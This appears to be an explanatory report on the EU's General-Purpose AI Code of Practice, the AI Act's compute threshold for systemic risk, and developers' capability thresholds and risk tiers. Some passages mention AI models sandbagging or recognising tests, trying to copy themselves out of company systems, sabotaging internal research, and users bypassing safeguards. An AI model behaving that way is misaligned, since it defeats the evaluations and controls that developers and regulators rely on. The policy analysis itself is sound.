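# The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and the risk thresholds of frontier developers

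## What is the EU Code of Practice, and what counts as a risk threshold?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary rulebook for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, which underlie chatbots and coding assistants. Independent experts wrote it, and the European Commission published it on 10 July 2025. It is meant to help those companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's Regulation 2024/1689. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter concerns only developers of the most capable models, and those who sign it promise to define in advance how dangerous a model may become before they must act.

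Several of these developers had already published such thresholds, and nearly all of them have their headquarters outside the EU. It is therefore unclear whether the EU has changed the thresholds themselves or only how companies write them down.

### The duties in the AI Act

Under the AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. The company that places such a model on the EU market is its provider. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* gives a working test, under which a model counts as general-purpose if it can generate language and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

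Every provider of a general-purpose model has the duties in Article 53, which the European Commission publishes in a consolidated text of July 2026. The provider must:

- keep technical documentation of the model, including its training, its testing and its evaluation results, and give it on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies;
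- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content used for training.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its parameters public are exempt from the two documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

Providers of models with systemic risk have further duties under Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They must assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level", report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. They must also notify the Commission that they have such a model. The Act presumes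 systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 operations.

Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate risk, but it doesn't specify a test result, capability or probability of harm at which a model becomes too risky to sell. Two providers could release very different models and both claim to have mitigated the risk. The Act points to codes of practice and technical standards for the missing detail.

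### Who wrote the Code, and what signing it proves

Article 56 of the Act provides for codes of practice. Under Articles 53 and 55, a provider may rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until a harmonised standard is published, meaning a European technical standard that a standards body adopts at the Commission's request. A provider that follows a harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity, so the authorities start by assuming that it meets the duties the standard covers. The Act attaches no such presumption to a code, so following the Code is a recognised way to demonstrate compliance but not conclusive evidence of it. Providers that use neither a code nor a standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission then assesses.

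In return, signatories mostly get convenience. On its page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promises them a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than other routes would give. The Commission and the AI Board, where the member states sit, have both confirmed that the Code is adequate. Since July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, has governed the procedure for such findings. Under it, the Commission takes "utmost account" of the Board's opinion, assesses whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, and publishes the result. A finding of adequacy applies to the text of the Code, not to whether a particular signatory follows it.

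The drafting was unusual for a document with this much legal significance. The Commission appointed independent experts from industry, academia and policymaking as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups. They produced several drafts, each followed by a round of comments. For example, participants and observers could submit written comments on the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) until 30 March 2025. The final version has 40 measures, according to EPRS (2025), the European Parliament's research service.

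In a statement accompanying the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, its chairs described feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts, as well as "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints. They called their own chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. They also wrote that they had drafted it on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would fall under the systemic risk duties.

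The companies that the chapter addresses did not write it, but they commented on it, and some had been publishing similar policies for almost two years. Where the Code resembles a company's policy, the policy may have influenced the Code.

### What the law means by systemic risk

In plain words, Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as a danger that comes from the abilities of the most capable general-purpose models, is large enough to matter for the EU as a whole, and can spread widely through the products and services built on a model. The danger may be to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society at large. A risk can also qualify through the model's reach alone, if that reach has a significant impact on the EU market.

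Which risks count as systemic can change as the technology advances. In its questions and answers on the subject, the European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models "at any given point in time", or from other models with an equivalent impact. The chairs of the safety chapter likewise took the core of the definition to be that the risk is specific to capabilities at or beyond those of the most advanced models. A danger that was systemic when one model had the relevant ability may therefore stop being systemic once that ability is common.

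The definition is also so broad that few people would call everything it covers catastrophic. The examples in *Recital 110*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, include major accidents and disruptions of critical sectors, but also harm to democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content.

The word "systemic" may confuse readers who know the AI safety literature, because the AI Act uses it differently. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves it for diffuse effects such as disruption of the labour market and loss of human autonomy, and classifies cyberattacks and biological weapons as malicious use. Under the AI Act, an AI-assisted attack that disrupted a critical sector could count as a systemic risk.

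### What developers had already published

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the concept in 2023, and the first company piloted such a policy that September. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR's comparison of these policies, lists twelve companies that had published one by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

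All twelve frameworks include safeguards on how a model may be deployed, and eleven include measures against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Nine contain capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer's policy requires stronger safeguards or a halt. Nine state conditions for stopping a deployment, and eight for stopping development. The harms they mention most often are help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that automate AI research.

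OpenAI's policy on biological and chemical weapons shows how a risk threshold works. In the version that METR quotes, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives meaningful help to a novice, someone with only basic relevant training, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The help must go beyond what the novice could have achieved with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI tests its models against this description. If a model falls short of it, this part of the policy places no special condition on release. If a model meets it, OpenAI commits not to deploy the model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and to have security controls in place while development continues. A higher level, "Critical", covers, for example, a model that could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat. OpenAI requires safeguards during the development of such a model, whether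 or not it plans to release it.

It is often unclear whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices with biological weapons. They also report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes reassuring test results harder to trust. A capability threshold cannot be more reliable than the tests used to determine whether a model has crossed it.

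### Five things that "setting a threshold" can mean

In debates about the Code, "threshold" can refer to at least five different decisions. These are easy to confuse, and the EU could have influenced one without affecting the others.

One kind of threshold, such as 10^25 operations, determines which models the rules cover. If the Commission raised that figure, Article 55 would apply to fewer models, but developers could keep their own risk thresholds unchanged.

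METR's comparison found that developers also differ widely in the risk domains, or types of harm, that they examine. Meta's framework covered cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. OpenAI's covered those and AI self-improvement, while Google DeepMind's also included harmful manipulation and misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. A company that does not examine manipulation has no risk threshold for it. Signatories of the Code's safety chapter must examine the risks specified in an appendix, along with any others they identify through a prescribed process.

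Most people in AI safety use "threshold" to mean a capability level, which is how capable a model must be in one domain before its developer has to act. Anthropic's policy, in the version METR compared, had two such levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reached the lower level if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and deploy such a weapon. It reached the higher level if it could substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme. If Anthropic had deleted the lower level, it could have trained and released considerably more capable models before any safeguard was required. Under the Code, signatories must set these levels themselves, as measurable "systemic risk tiers" defined in terms of capabilities.

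Developers that agree on the capability level can still differ on accepted risk, the risk a company will tolerate once safeguards are in place. Suppose two companies conclude that a model could help a novice make a known pathogen. One releases it behind a filter that a determined user can bypass in an afternoon, and the other waits until outside testers have failed to get through for a month. They have the same capability thresholds but disagree about what phrases like "sufficiently minimize" in OpenAI's policy or "acceptable levels" in Anthropic's require. A company can therefore relax its standards considerably without changing its capability thresholds, and outsiders would struggle to notice. Signatories of the Code must state and justify their criteria for accepting risk, with a safety margin, but the Code gives no figure for how much risk is too much.

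The last element is documentation, meaning what a company writes down about all of these choices, in how much detail and for whom. Signatories give the AI Office their unredacted frameworks and report on each model before placing it on the market. Documentation is the easiest behaviour for a rule to change, since a company can describe an existing threshold in much more detail without changing it. Better documentation is therefore weak evidence that companies have become more cautious, but it may still matter in the long run because a regulator can check a company's later conduct against its written reasons.

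### Why the question arises for the EU

The EU is a large market with few frontier developers. The chairs named OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as examples of the models their chapter was meant for, and all three come from American companies. None of the twelve companies in METR's comparison is from the EU. The best-known European developer, Mistral AI in France, has signed the Code.

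The EU's leverage over the others comes from its market. The Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the market in the Union, wherever the provider is established, according to the text reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A company that wants European customers must therefore satisfy the Commission. It may find a single global policy simpler to run than a separate European one, so EU rules could also influence what it does elsewhere.

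One argument against crediting the Code with developers' current thresholds is that the leading developers had chosen their risk domains and capability levels before it appeared. A signatory that defines its own tiers may be able to present the old ones under a new name. California's Senate Bill 53 also requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that covers how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and developers revise their policies for reasons of their own. Because a change made after the Code may have another cause, each of the five decisions has to be compared before and after the Code, and there must be some reason to credit the EU with any difference.

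## What does the EU's compute presumption decide?

The duties in Article 55 of the AI Act apply only to models with systemic risk. The Act identifies these models mainly by their training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. Training compute determines whether a developer has to assess systemic risk, but not how much risk the developer may accept.

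### How a model enters the category

*Article 51* of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as having systemic risk in either of two cases. The first is that the model has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. The second is that the European Commission decides the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to that standard. The Commission can decide this on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it.

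Applying that standard directly would mean comparing every new model with the best ones available. The law avoids this by presuming that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations, unless the provider can show otherwise.

Much of the practical detail comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), published eight days after the Code. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

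Under Article 52 of the AI Act, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the requirement, or of learning that it will. Developers have to reserve chips for a large training run well in advance, so they usually know the total compute before they start, and the Commission expects them to estimate it before the main pre-training run. They notify the Commission if the estimate is above 10^25 and otherwise keep monitoring the total. The notification gives the figure to two significant digits and describes how the provider arrived at it. A provider that fails to notify risks a fine, and the Commission can designate the model anyway.

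A provider may argue in its notification that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The burden of proof is on the provider, and the Commission wants to see benchmark results, or forecasts of them if training is unfinished. It also strongly advises providers to describe the model's architecture, number of parameters and expected use of tools. The duties for models with systemic risk apply from the moment the model meets the condition, and end only if the Commission accepts the argument and informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially.

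The Commission has ruled out safeguards as grounds for exempting a model from the systemic-risk category. In its view, a model with excellent filters against questions about weapons still poses systemic risk, and the filters are part of how the provider meets its duty to mitigate that risk.

A model can also enter the category with less than 10^25 operations, if the Commission designates it under the criteria in Annex XIII. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, which explains the reasoning behind the classification rules, lists examples of these criteria:

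- the quality or size of the training data;
- the number of business customers and end users;
- the kinds of input and output the model handles;
- its autonomy and scalability;
- the tools it can access.

In its FAQ on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence), the European Commission adds that autonomy or tool use can be decisive in designating the underlying model. The duties then start when the Commission informs the provider. After six months the provider can ask for a reassessment, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision.

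### Working out the number

For some "dense" language models, in which every parameter takes part in processing every piece of text, the Commission's guidelines give a standard approximation:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. Making a prediction takes about two (a multiplication and an addition), and working backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change takes about four more.

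Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is a convenient example because Meta published the necessary figures. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This is nearly four times the EU's figure. Austria's regulator RTR arrives at the same estimate, according to the German trade-press article *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. Because Meta released the model before August 2025, it has until 2 August 2027 to bring the model into compliance with the Act.

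At this size, training passes 10^25 floating-point operations after about 4.1 trillion tokens, roughly a quarter of the way through. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on the same text would finish at about 6.6 × 10^24, so the presumption would not apply to it.

The formula is less useful for models that activate only some of their parameters for each token. Developers of these models can instead estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the average share of that speed they achieved. In its example, the Commission assumes that Nvidia's H100 chip has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second and achieves half of it. At that rate, 10^25 operations take about 5.6 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips running for a little over three weeks.

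Providers may estimate training compute with any method they believe is accurate to within 30 percent. This tolerance matters only near the 10^25 threshold. A model estimated at 8 × 10^24 could be slightly over it, but no plausible error would bring Llama 3.1 405B below it.

The harder question is what to count. As a general rule, the Commission wants all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning, which is further training after the main run. It also includes the generation of synthetic training data that the developer keeps private. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts. Providers can leave out:

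- evaluations and adversarial testing;
- experiments that improved the model only by teaching the staff something;
- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- the training of auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score a model's answers during training;
- the training of a "parent" model in distillation, a technique in which a smaller model learns from a larger one.

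### The 10^23 indicator and modified models

The guidelines also set a much lower figure, 10^23, which helps to decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. They apply it to models that generate language and to models that generate images or video from text. The Commission chose 10^23 because it is typical of the compute used to train models with about a billion parameters. The training compute of its eight reference models ranges from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23.

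The consultation draft had suggested 10^22, according to *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The Commission raised the figure after deciding that several of its original example models were unrepresentative, since academic groups and non-profits had trained them purely for research.

The Commission accepts that the compute indicator can be wrong in either direction. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 operations is above the 10^23 figure, but it isn't a general-purpose model if transcription is all it does well. A model below the figure can still be general-purpose if it is unusually versatile. Because the figure appears only in the guidelines, the Commission can revise it without amending the law.

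The Commission treats a company that modifies someone else's model as the provider of a new model only if the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. A rough indicator is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU's 10^25 threshold for systemic risk. If the original model has systemic risk and the company cannot determine or estimate the model's training compute, it uses a third of that threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24.

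A company that modifies a systemic-risk model beyond this threshold must notify the Commission and take on the Article 55 duties itself. The Commission reasons that the original provider couldn't reasonably have foreseen how such an extensive change would affect the risk. It acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion.

A weakness of the one-third rule is that a company might remove a model's safety training with far less computation. The rule is only indicative, so the Commission could still treat the company as a provider if the systemic risk had changed significantly, but it would not learn of the change from the compute figures. The Commission regards further training by the original developer as part of the same model's lifecycle, and developers must keep counting compute after release.

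### How many models are above the line?

There is no reliable public count of the models the presumption covers. Developers of proprietary models generally don't publish their training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it from hardware, cost and performance. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, which is the natural source for an official count.

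The best recent indication of how many models will exceed the threshold is Bertuzzi's (2026) *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, which reported in April that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 in the following months. This is hard to compare with the 5 to 15 providers that the chairs of the safety chapter had in mind, because one provider can have many models. Still, a threshold meant to identify the most advanced models is less useful when dozens exceed it.

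American lawmakers set their lines ten times higher:

| Operations | Where the figure comes from | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | Commission guidelines, July 2025 | The model is probably general-purpose, and Article 53 applies |
| 10^25 | AI Act, Article 51 | The law presumes systemic risk, and Article 55 applies |
| 10^26 | US executive order of October 2023, revoked in January 2025 | The developer had to report to the federal government on training and safety tests |
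| 10^26 | California's Senate Bill 53 | The model counts as a "frontier model" |

Llama 3.1 405B falls under the EU's presumption but is well below California's threshold of 10^26 operations. A model of its size would need about 41 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold. On the chip assumptions above, 10,000 chips would reach the EU's threshold in three weeks and California's in almost eight months.

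The EU's lower figure covers more models, but it is also easier to contest, because it only creates a presumption.

### Has the Commission changed the figure?

Article 51 of the Act directs the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for example because algorithms have improved or hardware has become more efficient. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, which lets it adjust parts of a law without repeating the full legislative process. Recital 111 calls the number an "initial threshold" and says that benchmarks and other indicators should supplement it.

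The EU faced pressure to revise the threshold even before the duties applied. France and Germany wanted a higher figure to ease the burden on their own companies, according to Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the International AI Safety Report, also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief member states that September.

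In February 2026, the Commission's priorities for the year included a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), which relays an internal note seen by the news service MLex. The Commission had de-prioritised other items, including the criteria for systemic risk. Two months later, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to changing the threshold.

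The consolidated text of the Act dated 27 July 2026 still sets the threshold at 10^25. By that date, the Commission had not used its power to change the number, and the Digital Omnibus had not changed it either.

Developers have to plan training runs long in advance, so frequent changes to the compute threshold would make it harder for them to know which rules will apply to the finished model. But the longer the Commission waits to change it, the more notifications and rebuttals it can expect for models that are no longer near the frontier.

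### Is compute a good stand-in for risk?

The main argument for using compute is that a developer can estimate it before a model exists, whereas a test of dangerous capabilities needs at least a partly trained model. According to Recital 111, the full range of a model's abilities may become clear only after release, or once other companies start building with it. If the duties depended on test results alone, they could take effect too late to influence development.

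Compute is also easy to estimate and hard to dispute. It combines a model's size and the amount of training data in one number, which can be checked against chip logs. People could argue for months about whether a model gives "meaningful" help to a novice, but whether training used 4 × 10^25 or 5 × 10^25 operations usually doesn't affect the outcome.

The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capability. Its best-known problem is that better algorithms let developers get the same abilities from less computation. *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* points out that an efficient model below 10^25 may therefore be more dangerous than an inefficient one just above it. Meanwhile, more and more ordinary models exceed the threshold as chips improve and spending grows. Raising it to 10^26 would exclude many models that are no longer at the frontier, but also more of the small, capable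 ones.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and software adjusts its parameters according to how well it did, makes training compute harder to predict. The formula above covers a single pass over a fixed body of text, so it misses most of this computation. The guidelines partly address this by including any computation that directly updates the parameters and, as a general rule, any other computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. But a developer may not know in advance how much reinforcement learning it will do, which weakens the argument that compute can be measured early.

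Distillation is a more serious gap, in my judgement the most serious of those that critics raise.

A developer could train a parent model with 10^26 operations and then use it to teach a smaller one with 5 × 10^24. The smaller model may inherit many of the parent's abilities, but the parent's training doesn't count towards the smaller model's total. The compute used to generate private training data with the parent does count, though it may be a small share of that total. If the developer sells the parent in the EU, the duties cover at least that model. It is less clear whether they cover a parent kept in-house. The Commission treats a model as on the market when a company uses it for internal processes essential to a product, and it is debatable whether teaching another model qualifies.

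The training compute count excludes all computation at the time of use. Many current models give better answers when they can reason for longer, and developers can extend what a model does by connecting it to tools, all without further training. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet its legal obligations in the EU and California, OpenAI treats a one-time test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, because methods for drawing out a model's abilities keep improving. A training compute figure can understate a model's abilities in the same way.

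The usual reply to these objections is that compute is only a first filter. Providers of unremarkable models above the threshold can contest the presumption, and the Commission can designate dangerous models below it, using criteria that include autonomy and tool use. This design is reasonable, but it relies on the Commission noticing models that nobody had to report. The decision to give the systemic risk criteria a lower priority in 2026 is therefore a bad sign for catching dangerous models below the threshold.

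### Has the line changed what developers do?

If developers were avoiding the presumption, models would probably cluster just below 10^25, or developers would make smaller versions for Europe. Outsiders can't easily check for either, because so few developers publish how much compute they use. A developer might also stop training at 9 × 10^24 because it ran out of money, rather than to avoid the presumption.

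Any effect is probably small among the leading companies, because keeping a flagship model below 10^25 would mean competing with far less computation than rivals use, and would save only some paperwork, testing and security work that these companies partly do already. Smaller developers have more reason to stay below the threshold. France and Germany asked for a higher figure, which suggests that they expected the threshold to burden local companies, but the request isn't evidence that any of those companies trained a smaller model.

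The presumption's most visible effect is on the scope of developers' documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the models that fall under the EU's and California's legal definitions, so the compute thresholds help determine its scope. OpenAI says its older policy, the Preparedness Framework, "does not depend on specific legal compute thresholds".

The EU's presumption is based on training compute, whereas OpenAI's thresholds are based on capability. In both of OpenAI's documents, the level of concern for biological weapons depends on whether a model could help a novice create a known threat, which can't be determined from the number of training operations. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations may be poor at biology, and a distilled model with a tenth of the compute may be good at it. The EU presumes systemic risk only for the larger model, but OpenAI's policy would require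 stronger safeguards for the smaller one if it reached the capability level.

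## What does the Code require when a developer draws its own line?

Once a model falls under Article 55, its developer has to decide how much risk to accept. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) contains ten commitments, and the first seven set out the steps of that decision in order. The developer writes a policy, identifies the model's risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable, adds safeguards where they are not, and reports the outcome to the AI Office. The chapter defines these steps and their deadlines precisely, but it sets no level of risk at which every developer must stop.

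### Writing the policy (Commitment 1)

A signatory starts with a Safety and Security Framework, which covers all its models with systemic risk. The framework must include:

- the points during development at which the company will run quick, often automated tests, and its reasons for choosing them;
- its rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, including its systemic risk tiers;
- an outline of the safeguards it would need at each tier;
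- an estimate of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached;
- whether governments or other outsiders influence its decisions to proceed, and how;
- who in the company is responsible for systemic risk, and how the company will update the framework.

The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model, and at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

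METR's template for such a document, *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (last updated November 2025), describes a hypothetical developer that runs quick tests each time effective compute doubles, after each phase of further training, and before it gives the model new tools. The developer must then complete the full assessment before placing the model on the market.

A signatory reviews its framework at least every twelve months, and sooner if something undermines it, such as a serious incident. The review must list any times the company failed to follow the framework and explain why. Each new version needs a changelog that gives the reasons for the changes.

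The framework must also be "state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice. Best practice means whatever providers of models with systemic risk accept as the best way to assess and reduce those risks. A company whose policy is much looser than its competitors' would therefore struggle to meet the commitment, but if all the leading companies loosened their policies together, the standard could become weaker too.

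### Identifying the risks (Commitment 2)

Appendix 1.4 names four risks that every signatory must assess, whatever its model is for:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model could enable attacks or accidents, for example by making such weapons much easier to develop or more destructive.
- **Loss of control:** people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
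- **Cyber offence:** the model could enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model could enable someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

Because the list is compulsory, a signatory can't leave out a domain it finds inconvenient. This addresses companies' "cherry picking" of risks, as Siméon Campos, founder of the risk management organisation SaferAI, called it in *The EU Code of Practice* (2025).

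A developer can still set a tier that covers only part of a risk. METR's example tier for the first risk covers only chemical and biological weapons. METR left out radiological weapons because it expects them to kill relatively few people, and nuclear weapons because AI can't solve the problem of obtaining the material. These arguments are reasonable, but a developer that follows the example could assess all four risks and still have no tier for two of the weapon types that Appendix 1.4 names. METR cautions that its template may not fully comply with the Code.

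Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They list possible harms, considering examples such as major accidents, discrimination, concentration of power and animal welfare, and keep those that meet the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. A developer has considerable discretion in deciding which harms qualify, since it could reasonably conclude that a harm such as discrimination is serious but not specific to frontier models.

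For each risk, the developer writes scenarios of how the harm might happen. In one of METR's examples, an AI system finds weaknesses in the control systems of a power grid and attacks several substations at once, leaving major cities without power for more than a week. Campos considers these scenarios one of the chapter's most important additions. He argued that companies had rarely published the scenarios behind their thresholds, so outsiders couldn't judge whether the thresholds were in the right place.

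### Analysing the risks (Commitment 3)

The developer now gathers evidence on each risk. Some of it, such as incident records, forecasts and expert interviews, doesn't depend on the model. The rest comes from testing the model, and Appendix 3 sets demanding conditions for these tests.

Testers must try to draw out everything the model can do, with at least the skill of a relevant attacker. They must also reduce the risk of sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly because it recognises a test. They need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and the chapter gives 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most tests.

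Independent outside evaluators must test the model as well. A signatory can go without them if it has searched early and found nobody qualified, for example after a public call that stayed open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The developer next models how the harm could occur and estimates its probability and severity. In *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Henry Papadatos, who commented on the drafts of the Code, called this a major advance because companies usually only compared test results with capability thresholds. A risk estimate also depends on who would misuse the model, how often and with what result.

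How much this helps depends on the form of the estimate. Campos hoped for ranges, such as a 1 to 10 percent chance that someone misuses a model to kill more than a thousand people. But the chapter also accepts qualitative estimates, and one of its examples is "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high". A signatory could satisfy this measure with labels like these, provided they rest on state-of-the-art methods, and the AI Office would find them hard to check or to compare with another company's.

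### Setting the tiers (Measure 4.1)

Under Commitment 4, the developer decides which risks it will accept. Measure 4.1 requires it to define appropriate systemic risk tiers for each of the four specified risks. It must do the same for any other risk it has identified, but can use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable for that risk. The tiers must meet three conditions.

**Risk tiers must describe model capabilities.** A developer can add other measures, such as the model's tendency to deceive people or an estimate of the risk, but it can't define a tier by expected deaths alone. This suits companies that already have frontier safety frameworks, since their thresholds mostly describe capabilities.

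**The tiers must be measurable.** The chapter doesn't explain what this means. A tier for models that are "dangerously good at hacking" would presumably fail, while one for models that solve half of a defined set of hacking challenges would pass. Campos said no company had systematically committed in advance to stopping at a particular score for all its risks, although some had probably done so internally. Some risks are much harder to measure than others. METR's template has a numerical tier for cyberattacks, but for manipulation it has only a placeholder and a reminder that the developer should define a measurable tier.

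**At least one risk tier must be one the model has not reached.** If a new model reaches the highest tier, the developer has to add a higher one. Otherwise a developer's model could pass the last threshold, and nothing further in its policy would require it to act. The chapter requires the next tier to be "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, but sets no other limit on how far above the current model it can be.

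The framework has to outline the safeguards that each tier would require, so a model that reaches a tier isn't automatically unacceptable. A tier can mean that the company may continue once those safeguards work.

The developer must then describe how it will use the tiers to judge each risk and how it will judge the overall risk from the model. The overall judgement matters because risks that are acceptable individually may not be acceptable together. The Code doesn't prescribe a method for combining them. METR's August 2025 version of the template cited one possible kind of limit from another framework, which allows no more than a 10 percent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

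The developer must also justify its approach by showing how using the tiers "ensures" that the risks are acceptable. This justification could be circular, because the glossary doesn't define "acceptable". It defines acceptance criteria as the criteria that signatories use to decide whether risks are acceptable. A developer could argue that its tiers are right because they keep risk acceptable, and that the risk is acceptable because the model meets the requirements of its tiers. A convincing justification would need an outside reference, such as the risk society tolerates from another technology, but the Code doesn't require one.

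Finally, the developer must apply a safety margin that takes account of three kinds of uncertainty:

- the risk may grow after the assessment, for example because the model becomes more capable;
- the assessment may be wrong, for example because testers failed to draw out the model's full ability;
- the safeguards may fail, or people may find ways around them.

The developer chooses the size of the margin, which must be appropriate to the risk. Margins can matter as much as the tiers, because a company that doubts its own tests has to act before the measured result reaches the threshold.

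Campos thought this part of the chapter made relatively little difference, because most leading companies already had thresholds of some kind. In his view, it mainly makes thresholds standard practice.

### Deciding whether to proceed (Measure 4.2)

Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. If they aren't, or if the signatory can foresee that they soon won't be, it must act before proceeding, if necessary by delaying the release, restricting who can use the model, or withdrawing a model already on the market. It then adds safeguards, identifies and analyses the risks again, and decides again whether they are acceptable.

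A developer can repeat this cycle any number of times, improving its safeguards until it concludes that the risk is acceptable, so Measure 4.2 is more likely to delay a release than to prevent it permanently. According to Campos, this is still stricter than some earlier company policies. He thought it would stop a company from passing its own threshold and continuing with temporary safeguards because the planned ones weren't ready.

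The duty covers development and the company's own use as well as sales. Papadatos pointed out, however, that the AI Act regulates only models placed on the EU market, so models that a company uses only for its own AI research fall outside the Code. He considered this a crucial gap for loss of control, because a model used only internally could still sabotage its developer's work.

### Adding safeguards and checking again (Commitments 5 and 6)

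The chapter distinguishes between safety mitigations, which limit what people can do with the model or how it behaves, and security mitigations, which prevent theft and unauthorised access.

Developers may choose their own safety mitigations. The chapter suggests filtering the training data, monitoring what users ask, training the model to refuse certain requests, and giving access to vetted users first. The mitigations they choose must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". The more a developer relies on a safeguard when it declares a risk acceptable, the more thoroughly it has to test whether people can bypass it.

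The security rules are more specific. Each signatory names the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include outside groups with roughly the ability of ten experienced professionals, working for several months with a budget of up to €1 million, and insiders, including AI models trying to copy themselves out of the company's systems. Appendix 4 lists measures such as encrypting the model's parameters and limiting who can reach them. A developer can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. Campos compared the result to level three on a common scale for the security of AI models, at which attackers other than states can't steal the parameters.

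The security commitment does not apply to models that are less capable than at least one freely downloadable model. An attacker would gain little by stealing such a model, since a better one is available for free.

### Reporting and the remaining commitments (7 to 10)

Before placing a model on the market, the signatory prepares a Model Report, in which it must:

- justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, including the size of the safety margin;
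- name the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail;
- describe how it made the decision and whether outsiders influenced it;
- give the test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test;
- compare the risk with safeguards to the risk from the model at full ability;
- include any available reports by outside evaluators;
- outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months.

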